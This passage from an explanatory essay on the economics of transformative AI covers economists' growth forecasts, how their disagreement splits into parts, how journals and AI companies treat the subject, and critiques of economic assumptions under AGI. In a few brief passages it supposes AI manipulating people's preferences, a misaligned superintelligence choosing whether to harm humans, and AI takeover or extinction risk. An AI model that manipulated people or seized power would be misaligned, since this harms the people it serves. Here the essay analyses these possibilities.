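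The researchers also asked about policy, on which the groups disagreed more. Among economists, 72 percent supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14 percent wanted a federal job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. The two groups expect almost the same growth, so different growth forecasts can't explain this gap. Economists also predicted that a job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy on the list, so their objection can't be that it would fail to get people into work.

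### Is 3.5 percent growth compatible with such capable AI?

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are a poor test of this because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, and AI that capable need not exist during the forecast period. Forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test, since firms would have had well over a decade to put the technology to use.

The economists' other answers are consistent with 3.5 percent growth. In the rapid scenario, they expect labour productivity to grow 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s while labour force participation falls by around 0.4 percent a year, which implies growth of about 3.6 percent before any change in population. They also expect care and service jobs to rise from 46 to 57 percent of the labour force by 2050, while skilled trades and industrial work shrink from 13 to 8 percent. Workers would still receive 45 percent of all income, down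 from 55 percent today. In such an economy, people still do essential work that machines don't, and these weak links hold back growth.

It is doubtful that AI would contribute as little as the forecasts imply. The researchers calculate that the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than under the economists' own views about AI. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited output in just 20 percent of the economy would produce the same gain, even if displaced workers did nothing else. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would take about 40 percent. Yet in the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks two decades before 2050. The comparison is somewhat unfair because machines that only match the cost of a human worker add little at first, but they would have had twenty years to get cheaper.

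Slow adoption doesn't fully explain the difference. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They seem to expect wide use but only a modest benefit from each hour of use.

Another explanation, from McCluskey, is that many respondents assumed AI would stop improving soon after 2030. The scenarios didn't describe AI after that date, so respondents could make their own assumptions about the next twenty years. Growth of 3.5 percent would be quite believable if progress stalled, but it is harder to defend if AI keeps improving until machines can do all the work, including building more machines. In the simplest model of full automation, an economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year grows at 3.5 percent only if a machine takes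 about three years to produce output worth what it cost. If machines take less time than that, growth is higher.

A boom could also come and go before 2045. McCluskey quotes an economist who argued that AI would raise growth most while industries were adopting it, so growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if adoption had already peaked. The researchers did not ask for growth forecasts between 2030 and 2044. They filled in those years by drawing a straight line between the earlier and later rates, so a respondent who expected 15 percent growth in the 2030s and 3 percent afterwards would look like someone who expected no boom.

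Some respondents may have found it hard to write down large numbers. Another economist described a best case of "material utopia for all" and entered it as 20 percent growth, but added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. The survey paper also acknowledges that respondents may have relied too heavily on the charts of past growth shown next to the questions.

So a forecast of 3.5 percent makes sense if AI stalls after 2030 or the boom is over by the late 2040s. If machines instead surpass people at most tasks and then improve for another two decades, the forecast makes sense only if weak links severely limit growth. The survey results don't show which of these scenarios the economists had in mind.

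### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists and AI forecasters would make similar predictions if they agreed on how capable AI would become. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this on their own respondents and came to the opposite conclusion.

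Their method divides up the variation in the forecasts. Suppose someone picks a scenario at random, using the respondents' probabilities, then picks a respondent, then draws a growth rate from the range that respondent gave for that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a spread of growth rates. If $Y$ is growth, $R$ the scenario and $I$ the respondent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R, I)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R])$$

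The first term is each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario. The second is disagreement between people about growth within the same scenario. The third comes from not knowing which scenario will happen, and the researchers split it into individual uncertainty and disagreement. For the economists, the shares are as follows.

| Source of variation | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 | Participation in 2050 |
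|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation arises because individual economists are very unsure what will happen, not because they disagree with each other. Their disagreement is almost entirely about the economy. In the first column, disagreement about the economy accounts for about fifty times as much of the variation as disagreement about AI progress. The AI experts show the same pattern, although they disagree more than the economists do about the economic effects in the late 2040s and 2050.

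The result is less general than it looks, however. With two scenarios, the last row of the table equals

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \times (\mu_{\text{rapid}} - \mu_{\text{other}})^2$$

where $p$ is each person's probability of rapid progress and the two $\mu$ terms are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it. The economists' averages are only about one percentage point apart. However fiercely they disagreed about the odds of rapid progress, it could hardly affect their growth forecasts, because they think rapid progress makes little difference to growth.

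The researchers' worked example shows that the answer can easily change. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while a second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Without rapid progress, both expect a little over 2 percent. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for more of the variation (11 percent) than disagreement about the economy (3 percent), which is Cunningham's result. Whether he is right about a group therefore depends partly on how much its members think AI matters.

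The calculation also left out much of the disagreement. To stop a few extreme answers from dominating, the researchers capped growth at 10 percent when combining forecasts, so a forecast like McCluskey's could count as 10 percent at most. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. But the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points of growth, so a rough correction would raise the 0.3 percent in the first column to no more than about 2 percent.

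McCluskey's objection to the 2050 figures is more damaging. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid, so the choice of scenario barely changes his forecast for 2050. Someone who thinks AI will stall in 2031 might choose the same scenario and forecast 3 percent growth. They disagree about AI, but the method counts this as disagreement about the economy. Bayesian Investor adds that the distinction between AI progress and its economic effects breaks down over longer periods, because if AI can set up and run new companies, how fast it spreads depends on how capable it is.

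Other evidence supports the survey's conclusion. A separate group of experts who answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were hardly different. Economists who gave rapid progress above-average odds expected only slightly higher growth than the rest. People also disagree about growth when they assume the same AI. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated the effects of AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Besiroglu thought growth of 20 percent or more was fairly likely. Clancy, in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, calls that pretty unlikely, though he does expect somewhat faster growth.

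Moll and Imas also accept an explosion in AI capabilities and still expect growth of 4 to 5 percent. Acemoglu fits Cunningham's account better, since he says huge gains would need something close to AGI and doubts that it is near. People whose forecasts fall within the survey's narrow range disagree mainly about how AI will affect the economy. Across the much wider range from Acemoglu to McCluskey, people also disagree about how capable AI will become, and no study has measured how much each disagreement contributes.

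### What AI researchers expect

If the survey's AI experts were unusually cautious, larger and differently chosen groups might give earlier dates for advanced AI, but the evidence for that is weak. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Those answers are now several years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a three-year panel that regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. That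 is much more disagreement than Karger and Kuusela's economists showed about growth.

The panel has underestimated at least some kinds of progress. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the one on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. This suggests that the experts' dates were too late for mathematics, although a single early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast.

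The panel's more recent forecasts still put general abilities decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panellists estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The standard is high, since a single occupation can delay the date, and AI could transform the economy before meeting it. But people with these expectations have little reason to forecast explosive growth for the 2030s. Economists who leave it out of their central forecasts therefore disagree with the leaders of a few AI companies and with forecasters such as McCluskey, rather than with a consensus among AI researchers.

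### Why hasn't debate brought the two sides together?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament designed to produce agreement among 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster initially said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The participants then read each other's arguments, with prizes for correctly predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the AI experts' median was still 25 percent, but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, so the experts' estimate went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

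One possible reason was that participants had dozens of questions and little time for each. The institute therefore asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to spend two months on the dispute. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on it and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay's writer took the sceptical side in Asterisk's 2023 debate, so he is almost certainly Clancy. His explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, and weak evidence should not change people's minds much. He gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces runaway growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others, so a reader who already doubts the first set learns little about which outcome to expect. People fall back on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost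 nothing to do with AI.

Two reasonable people can remain far apart even if they agree about what each piece of evidence is worth. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a sceptic starts at 5 percent and a believer starts at 25 percent, the believer's odds will still be about six times the sceptic's after both have seen the same evidence.

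| How much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 5% | 25% |
| 2 times | 10% | 40% |
| 10 times | 34% | 77% |
| 100 times | 84% | 97% |

Weak evidence moves both people in the same direction but leaves them further apart in percentage points. They come close to agreement only when the evidence is overwhelming. This explains why the tournament did not close the gap, but not why the superforecasters moved away from the AI experts after hearing their case. The superforecasters must have found the experts' arguments worse than expected, or their own side's arguments more convincing.

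Clancy's explanation is also too generous to both sides, because starting beliefs can be wrong. A belief formed by watching an economy grow at 2 percent is reliable only if AI resembles earlier technologies. People who expect explosive growth similarly assume that machines able to replace workers would have much the same effect as a rapidly growing population. McCluskey relies on this comparison and saw no sign that other participants had considered it, whereas Moll and Imas considered and rejected it.

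Growth statistics are unlikely to provide overwhelming evidence soon. AI Frontiers traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test, but the two sides mostly predict similar growth for the next few years. McCluskey expects growth of 32 percent a year after 2030, but thinks AI's effects on the whole economy will start to become obvious only around the beginning of that year. Until then, both he and the median economist would predict GDP growth of about 2.5 percent, so a result near that would give neither much reason to change their mind.

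## How do economists and their journals treat work on transformative AI?

Economists in the 2026 survey gave, on average, a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Critics say that if economists believed this, they would be studying transformative AI urgently, and that economists hold back because working on the subject could damage their reputations.

Research output partly supports the critics. *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, a June 2026 Hindustan Times article reprinted from The Economist, reports that two months into the covid-19 pandemic, nearly a third of new NBER working papers dealt with it in some way. AI's share of NBER papers has grown only slowly since ChatGPT appeared, and even in 2024 there were more papers on covid than on AI.

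Covid is a harsh comparison, though, because it closed whole industries within weeks and economists could see the damage in the data almost at once. Average unemployment in rich countries is still about what it was when ChatGPT came out, and GDP statistics contain almost nothing specific to AI. Economists studying AI's effect on the whole economy in 2023 had very little to measure.

The NBER comparison also counts all work on AI together. RePEc, a database of economics papers, circulates a list of new AI papers most weeks. Greiner (2026), in *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25*, lists a paper on AI and self-control and another on why working with AI may fail to make people more productive. Neither title suggests a paper about machines that do nearly everything. Nobody seems to have counted the papers on transformative AI separately, so the statistics show that economists were slow to study AI but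 not how much they neglect transformative scenarios.

### A workshop on transformative AI

For the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025), Brynjolfsson had asked authors to suspend disbelief, so nobody had to defend the idea that transformative AI could exist. Even so, Cunningham judged that about half the papers dealt with existing AI. The reasons participants offered included a fear of seeming credulous to colleagues.

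The chapter summaries by Agrawal and colleagues make Cunningham's estimate plausible. Manning and Aguirre found that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Their finding would be just as useful if AI never got much better. Coyle and Poquiz wrote about an old problem, the failure of GDP statistics to count free digital services.

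Other contributors did what the organisers asked. Restrepo worked out what happens to wages under AGI, and Korinek and Lockwood asked what governments could tax once wages are a tiny part of income. Charles Jones estimated how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Even if only half of the sixteen chapters are like these, that is a big change from the NBER's 2019 volume on AI, which was mainly about narrow systems.

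### Seven desk rejections

Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has described in detail what happened when he tried to publish *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper he wrote with Prettner. It covers scenarios from abundance to human extinction ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of disaster from AI). Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low risk of extinction justifies very large spending on safety. Growiec adds in his summary of the paper that in some cases people would be better off not developing transformative AI at all.

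Audiences at seminars and conferences liked the paper, but editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One of the journals was *Futures*, which describes itself as a journal of "futures, visioning, anticipation and foresight". According to Growiec, it rejected the paper because the topic was outside its scope. On the eighth submission, the journal sent the paper to two referees, one of whom wrote four short sentences, and then rejected it.

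Both referees complained that the paper's probabilities lacked empirical support. Growiec answers that nobody can measure how often superhuman AI wipes out humanity, and that the argument doesn't need a precise figure. He is right that the argument can hold even when the probabilities are very uncertain. Suppose people value their own lives at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they write safety rules. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Reducing it by 0.01 percentage points is still worth $1,000 per person, or about 1 percent of GDP.

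But those calculations assume that the spending would achieve the reduction in risk. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and any estimate would be as subjective as p(doom). This would have been a stronger objection for a referee to raise.

One referee also objected that the definitions of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) and corrigibility (its openness to correction) were too abstract and came with no way to put them into practice. Growiec replies that no way exists yet because alignment is unsolved. The referee's demand was an odd one to make of economic theory, since growth models have included a term for technology since the 1950s without explaining how to develop it. The complaint would be fairer if the paper had told governments which safety projects to fund.

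Another objection in the reports was that an AI takeover might be reversible. Growiec answered it with a joke about action heroes, but it was the most reasonable of the objections. Extinction is permanent, but people might recover from a takeover that left them alive. A 50 percent chance of recovery would halve the expected loss, but the loss would still be enormous. The objection was therefore a good reason to ask for another calculation rather than reject the paper.

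It is hard to say how unusual Growiec's experience was. If every journal desk-rejected 60 percent of submissions at random, about 3 percent of papers would get seven desk rejections in a row. Weak or badly targeted papers would do so far more often, and nobody has compared Growiec's paper with papers of similar quality on other subjects. Its warm reception at seminars doesn't resolve the question, because an audience can find a paper interesting without having to vouch for it as a referee does.

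A journal published in Vilnius did accept an earlier paper on much the same subject, Growiec (2024), *Existential risk from transformative AI*. A commenter on Growiec's account reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and found it even harder to publish on surviving a nuclear winter. This suggests editors may be wary of papers about catastrophes in general. In May, Growiec and Prettner (2026) posted replication files for the rejected paper, which they now call an article. Authors often post such files once a journal has accepted their work, but these don't include a journal's name.

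### Why economists might hold back

George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, offered a general explanation before ChatGPT existed. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), he argues that the profession rewards "hard" (precise) research over "soft" research, so economists neglect important questions that they can't answer precisely. He wants journals and universities to be much more tolerant in deciding whom to publish and promote. Another economist, Eric Rasmusen, doubts that envy of physics still explains the bias and suggests that economists value difficulty as a sign of hard work.

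Akerlof's argument fits research on extinction, or on who would hold power after AGI, where there is little to measure. It fits growth theory less well, because an equation in which output becomes infinite is as precise as any other, and economists have been publishing such equations for decades.

Growiec puts more weight on the demand for data. Companies replace AI models so quickly that economists may still be measuring the effects of GPT-3 when people are using GPT-5. In a separate comment, he also says that referees dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) came out as an NBER working paper and then appeared in the Journal of Monetary Economics, a leading journal, in 2026. It draws on standard research about unemployment, so it may be the kind of paper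 that Growiec says is easier to publish.

Economists also remember earlier false alarms. In 1964 a group of prominent Americans warned President Johnson that automated production would soon need very little human labour. Five years later, US unemployment was 3.5 percent. Economists have told a worried public for two centuries that machines don't cause lasting mass unemployment, and they have been right, so they have good reason to doubt the next warning. The Hindustan Times article cites a University of Chicago survey in which only 11 percent of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade. Economists who don't expect such a rise can reasonably prefer to study something else.

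However, displaced workers found new jobs in the past because there were still tasks that machines couldn't do, and AGI might leave few of those. A subject can also deserve attention without being likely. Joel Becker of METR, a research institute that tests AI models, quotes an argument of Cunningham's in *Economists, mobilize*. Cunningham argues that economists should treat the prospect of AI outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks as urgently as covid or the Second World War, because there is a greater than 10 percent chance of it happening within ten years.

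The surveyed economists gave a 14 percent chance of AI of roughly similar power by 2030. So they seem to accept Cunningham's starting point, but not necessarily his next step, that such AI would be an unprecedented shock. Even in that case, their median forecast was economic growth of 3.5 percent a year.

Some economists also fear looking foolish. Becker tells economists to accept that colleagues may take them for cranks, and says that some tenured professors in top-ten departments agree with him privately. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, said in October 2026 that if he were running the council today, he would choose current AI systems over 20 of its staff. Furman (2026) writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that the reaction was generally negative, even from friends and former colleagues.

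Furman is too well established for this to hurt his career much, although a graduate student might take it as a warning. But the episode is weak evidence of how colleagues would treat someone who builds a model of AGI, because Furman was talking about today's AI and some of the people who objected had done the jobs he proposed to cut.

If career risk discourages economists from studying transformative AI, most of the work on it should come from people with secure reputations. Nordhaus, Aghion and Charles Jones fit that pattern, but this is weak evidence of career risk because eminent economists write the best-known papers on most subjects. Commenters on *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, an online post about economic models, suggested a simpler obstacle. Climate economists can take their scenarios from an international scientific panel, while economists who want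 to use AI forecasts have no comparable authority to cite.

### How many economists take it seriously?

Well over a dozen economists take transformative AI seriously, although some critics say fewer than a dozen do. The introduction to the NBER volume alone names 28 authors, so even if half of them wrote about existing AI, 14 would remain. Six others, Nordhaus, Aghion, Tonetti, Moll, Trammell and Halperin, have published on the possibility of very rapid growth.

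Economics would still apply if machines did all the work, because somebody would own the machines and governments would still need revenue. Korinek and Lockwood, for example, have written a chapter about taxing the machines. One reply to the critics is therefore wrong about this case. It holds that economics, as the study of scarcity, is of little use at the extremes, because nothing is scarce if everyone is dead and very little is scarce if machines do all the work.

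The strongest evidence against a taboo on discussing transformative AI is a four-sentence statement that Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised in July 2026. It says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, Axios (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

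Signing didn't commit anyone to a forecast, since the statement says only that these things may happen. Acemoglu signed it a month after repeating his very low productivity estimate to Fortune. He also thinks AI will likely displace 10 percent of jobs in that time, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution granted that AI might have big effects, and attacked the statement mainly for urging policymakers to act before they know what they are doing. The list of signatories is also a poor guide to what economists are researching, because signing takes a minute and a paper can take years.

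Leading publications have also become more open to the subject. Jones's essay on weak links appeared in the Summer 2026 issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, as Conversable Economist notes. However, that journal's editors commission most of what they print, and the NBER's organisers also chose their authors. Both cases show that senior economists want to discuss the subject, but neither bears on Growiec's complaint, which is about unsolicited papers. Wang and Wong's article is better evidence on how journals treat those, though it is a single paper.

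Central banks have also shown interest. The Chicago Fed's Karger co-led the 2026 survey, and the San Francisco Fed invited Jones to give a seminar, *AI and Economic Growth*, that covered AI's risks as well as its benefits. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab offers a course on the economics of transformative AI with two lectures on growth and extinction risk.

The anecdotes on each side show that obstacles exist and that some economists get past them, but not whether transformative AI is harder to publish on than any other speculative subject. Journals could help settle that question by releasing their desk-rejection rates for papers on transformative AI and for other theoretical work.

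### Economists at AI companies

Outside universities, interest in transformative AI now helps an economist's career. The Hindustan Times article estimates that a few dozen economists have taken jobs at the big AI companies, where even fairly junior posts can pay $300,000 a year or more. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, came from Duke University. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jones, Korinek and Imas all took such jobs between May and July 2026 and are on leave from their universities. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July, and Anthropic says he did so as an independent expert.

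The companies offer data that academics can't get elsewhere, but they may control what their economists publish. Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, reportedly frustrated by limits on what he could publish. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them release. Carson didn't name the companies, and he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms.

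An AI company might want its economists to lean either way, since investors like to hear that AI will transform the economy, but politicians would rather hear that it won't destroy jobs. In July 2026 Google published a report that found AI was helping workers instead of replacing them, while the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has unemployment of nearly 12 percent.

Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research, told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future of total automation and neglect other effects, such as worse jobs. If she is right, company money could make transformative AI look like a more urgent subject than it is. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports a related worry from Acemoglu, who hopes the companies don't want economists merely to promote their views or add to the hype.

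Companies may also influence academics who never take such a job. Stephen Casper, now at Harvard, said most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. No journal asks authors which jobs they hope to get, so disclosing their employers would not reveal this influence.

Grants create a milder version of the same problem. A funder that worries about advanced AI, such as Coefficient Giving, will tend to support researchers who consider it plausible, and this can bias the literature even if every author is honest.

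The NBER programme behind the transformative AI workshop gets its funding from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Safety funding may soon become harder to separate from the AI industry. Guggenheim reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, are looking for causes to support. Any research they fund would depend on money made from AI.

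## Which assumptions of standard economics might advanced AI break?

More research on transformative AI will help only if economists' concepts still fit a world with AGI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that they mostly don't. His criticism applies to models of explosive growth as well as to the small estimates. An economic model represents the whole economy with a few numbers and equations, so most of the hard thinking goes into choosing what to include. Kulveit thinks economists usually get the mathematics right but rely on assumptions so basic that they never write them down. He put the odds that Acemoglu's central assumptions hold at about one in a thousand, and the odds for those behind Philip Trammell's essay on capital in the 22nd century at about one in a hundred.

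Kulveit supposes that a model makes ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.6 percent. This figure depends heavily on the probability chosen, and at 90 percent each it would be 35 percent. The calculation also supposes that the ten assumptions are independent and that an error in any one would overturn the model's result. A critic has to show both case by case.

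### Consumers, preferences and property

In standard models, only people consume. Firms' profits go to human owners, who spend them on what they want. Kulveit points out that an AI with its own capital and goals would also spend for its own ends, and that economists should probably count this as consumption. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, uses slavery to show how much GDP can depend on accounting. Food for slaves was presumably a business cost, like fuel for a tractor. If the slaves become free workers, the same meals count as consumption, and GDP rises although nobody has grown more food.

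Once AIs count as consumers, total output can grow while human consumption falls. If the economy grew tenfold while the human share of consumption fell from 100 to 5 percent, people would consume half as much as before.

Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people facing far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants by coercion, or just by pointing out consequences. If AI could do this to adults, satisfied preferences would no longer be good evidence that people were doing well, since an AI could satisfy them equally by making people content with less. Economists have models of how families shape children's tastes, and Kulveit wonders whether anyone is applying them to AI.

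Most models also assume that property is secure. Kulveit describes a property right as often just a row in a database, worth something only while a state has the force, information and will to defend it. Any plan to tax the owners of machines also needs a government that can still collect. Byrnes argues that although economics courses teach that trading is better than going without, someone strong enough can do better by taking.

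*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses what incentives a misaligned superintelligence would have to help or harm people if no third party could make it keep a contract. Economists can therefore study incentives without assuming an enforcer, though few of the growth models drop that assumption.

### Neither labour nor capital

Byrnes mainly objects to the words "labour" and "capital". By AGI he means a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. A factory could make such bundles like any other machine, but they would find their own work, as people do.

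He argues that the market for AGI could never reach equilibrium. Wages needn't fall when more people join the workforce, because people find new things to do. Products get cheaper as factories make more of them, because the factories get better at making them. AGI would have both properties, so making more of it would lower its cost, and the lower cost would make it worth building still more.

One commenter replied that a market can clear at every moment while supply and price keep changing, and that economists routinely model this. The commenter is right, and existing models of full automation already contain Byrnes's loop, since their machines replace workers and also build more machines. Byrnes says he is criticizing economists' reflexes, not their formal models, and that he doesn't object to those who think AGI would have enormous effects but don't expect it soon. His claim is therefore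 about economists' psychology, and his evidence is what he has read and heard from them.

Jakub Growiec had the same problem with labour and capital and proposed a replacement. In the framework that Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) set out in *Hardware and Software*, production needs physical action and instructions for that action:

$$Y = F(\text{hardware}, \text{software})$$

In Growiec's hardware-software framework, a bricklayer's arms and a crane are both hardware, while a foreman's plan and a scheduling program are both software. Machines can replace people within each category, but hardware and software can't replace each other, because instructions can't lift a brick. Growiec's own summary, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, reserves "automation" for replacing human thought and calls the replacement of muscle "mechanization".

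Some essential thinking still requires people, which limits output. If AI could do all of this thinking, people would find work only while they cost less than the AI. Output would eventually grow as fast as computing power, a rate that Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 percent a year.

This gives AGI a sensible place in the model, as software that needs hardware to run on. But under full automation the equation makes output proportional to the number of machines, which older models already predicted. The new categories also don't settle who owns the machines or what an AI wants, and Kulveit worries most about the assumptions economists make on those two points.

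### Which conclusions fail?

One reader broadly agreed with Kulveit but wanted an example of a model whose conclusions fail once AIs can be consumers or can influence what people want. The reader thought forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share would still hold under both changes. Kulveit replied by naming Acemoglu and Trammell and pointing to critiques of their work that he had asked an AI to write.

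In the simplest model of full automation, if a machine takes three and a half years to produce output worth its own cost and owners invest a quarter of all output, the economy grows about 2 percent a year after wear and tear. With the same technology, an AI that owned machines and reinvested everything they made would expand its holdings by about 24 percent a year. If it started with 1 percent of all machines, it would own half of them after 24 years. Allowing for AI owners therefore seems to make explosive growth more likely.

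Forecasts about who benefits from growth, such as the forecast that it will make everyone rich, depend on this assumption, though forecasts of growth alone do not. In this example the human owners' wealth still grows by 2 percent a year, but they end up with a tiny share of a huge economy, and they keep even that only if somebody enforces their property rights.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

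Kulveit also criticizes a standard reassurance about jobs, which is based on the theory of comparative advantage. According to the theory, people can sell their work even to an AI that is better at everything, because an hour the AI spends on one job is an hour it can't spend on another. But if a company can start another copy of the AI, replacing that hour costs only as much as running the copy. Kulveit notes that the theory would still be true if wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or less than a tenth of a cent an hour in the United States.

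Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from much the same mechanism and reaches a far more cheerful result. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power and that computing power keeps growing. If all work is essential to growth, output in the long run becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + cH)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the number of workers, $c$ is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and $A$ is what a unit of computing power produces. The wage is $Ac$. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods, the accountant can earn $60,000.

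People might still do some work, such as live performance or hospitality, if the economy can grow without more of it. This doesn't raise the ceiling on their pay, because firms would automate the work if human labor cost more than the computing power needed to replace it.

Labour's share of income still falls to almost nothing, because $Q$ grows and $cH$ doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most $10^{18}$ operations a second and that the economy might one day perform $10^{54}$. Eight billion brains would together perform at most about $10^{28}$ operations a second.

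To show that workers needn't be worse off, Restrepo imagines moving 1 percent of them into a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before. Competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so the move can't raise total output. Those workers must therefore have been earning at least as much outside the zone as they produce inside it, which equals their wage before AGI. The argument still holds if computing power becomes cheap, because when goods take only computing power to make, a fall in its price lowers the cost of what workers buy as well as their pay.

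However, the zone's workers would also need 1 percent of the land, and the AGI economy may have a much more profitable use for it. Cunningham answered Restrepo with a model in which land is scarce and wages fall below subsistence. As Korinek describes, land was also the scarce resource before industrialisation, when human labour was not particularly valuable.

To illustrate the effect of land, suppose machines replace workers perfectly, the amount of land is fixed, and land earns 5 percent of income before AGI, which is about the highest share natural resources earn today. The table shows what happens as machines multiply the amount of work done. The elasticity of substitution here is between land and work.

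| Total work done (people alone = 1) | Wage, elasticity 1 | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Wages plus land rents, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 48% | 283% |
| 100 | 79% | 2.8% | 1,415% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.04% | 1,926% |

Scarce land lowers wages in both cases, but at an elasticity of one the fall is mild. Productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year would offset it even if the number of machines grew 30 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, a $60,000 salary drops to about $1,700 once machines do 99 times as much work as people. The dispute between Restrepo and Cunningham therefore depends on whether production requires an input that nobody can make more of, and on how essential that input is.

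Restrepo concedes that his argument breaks down if other finite resources matter, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* expects technological progress to slow in the long run and land and energy to become the main constraints. Trammell and Korinek say wages under full automation can rise or fall, depending on resources, returns to scale and the kind of technology people develop.

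Restrepo's second defence, in a footnote, is that wages and land rents together still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. The last column of the table supports this, but only for people as a group. Someone with no land gets only the wage, and landowners get their rents only if their title still holds in the AGI economy, so Kulveit's question about enforcement applies here too.

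Tools and machinery may be a bottleneck as well as land. *wages under superintelligence* describes how AI could outbid people for them, leaving people to earn what they can with their bare hands. People can build more tools but not more land. Even so, Epoch AI thinks AGIs may multiply faster than physical equipment for a while.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

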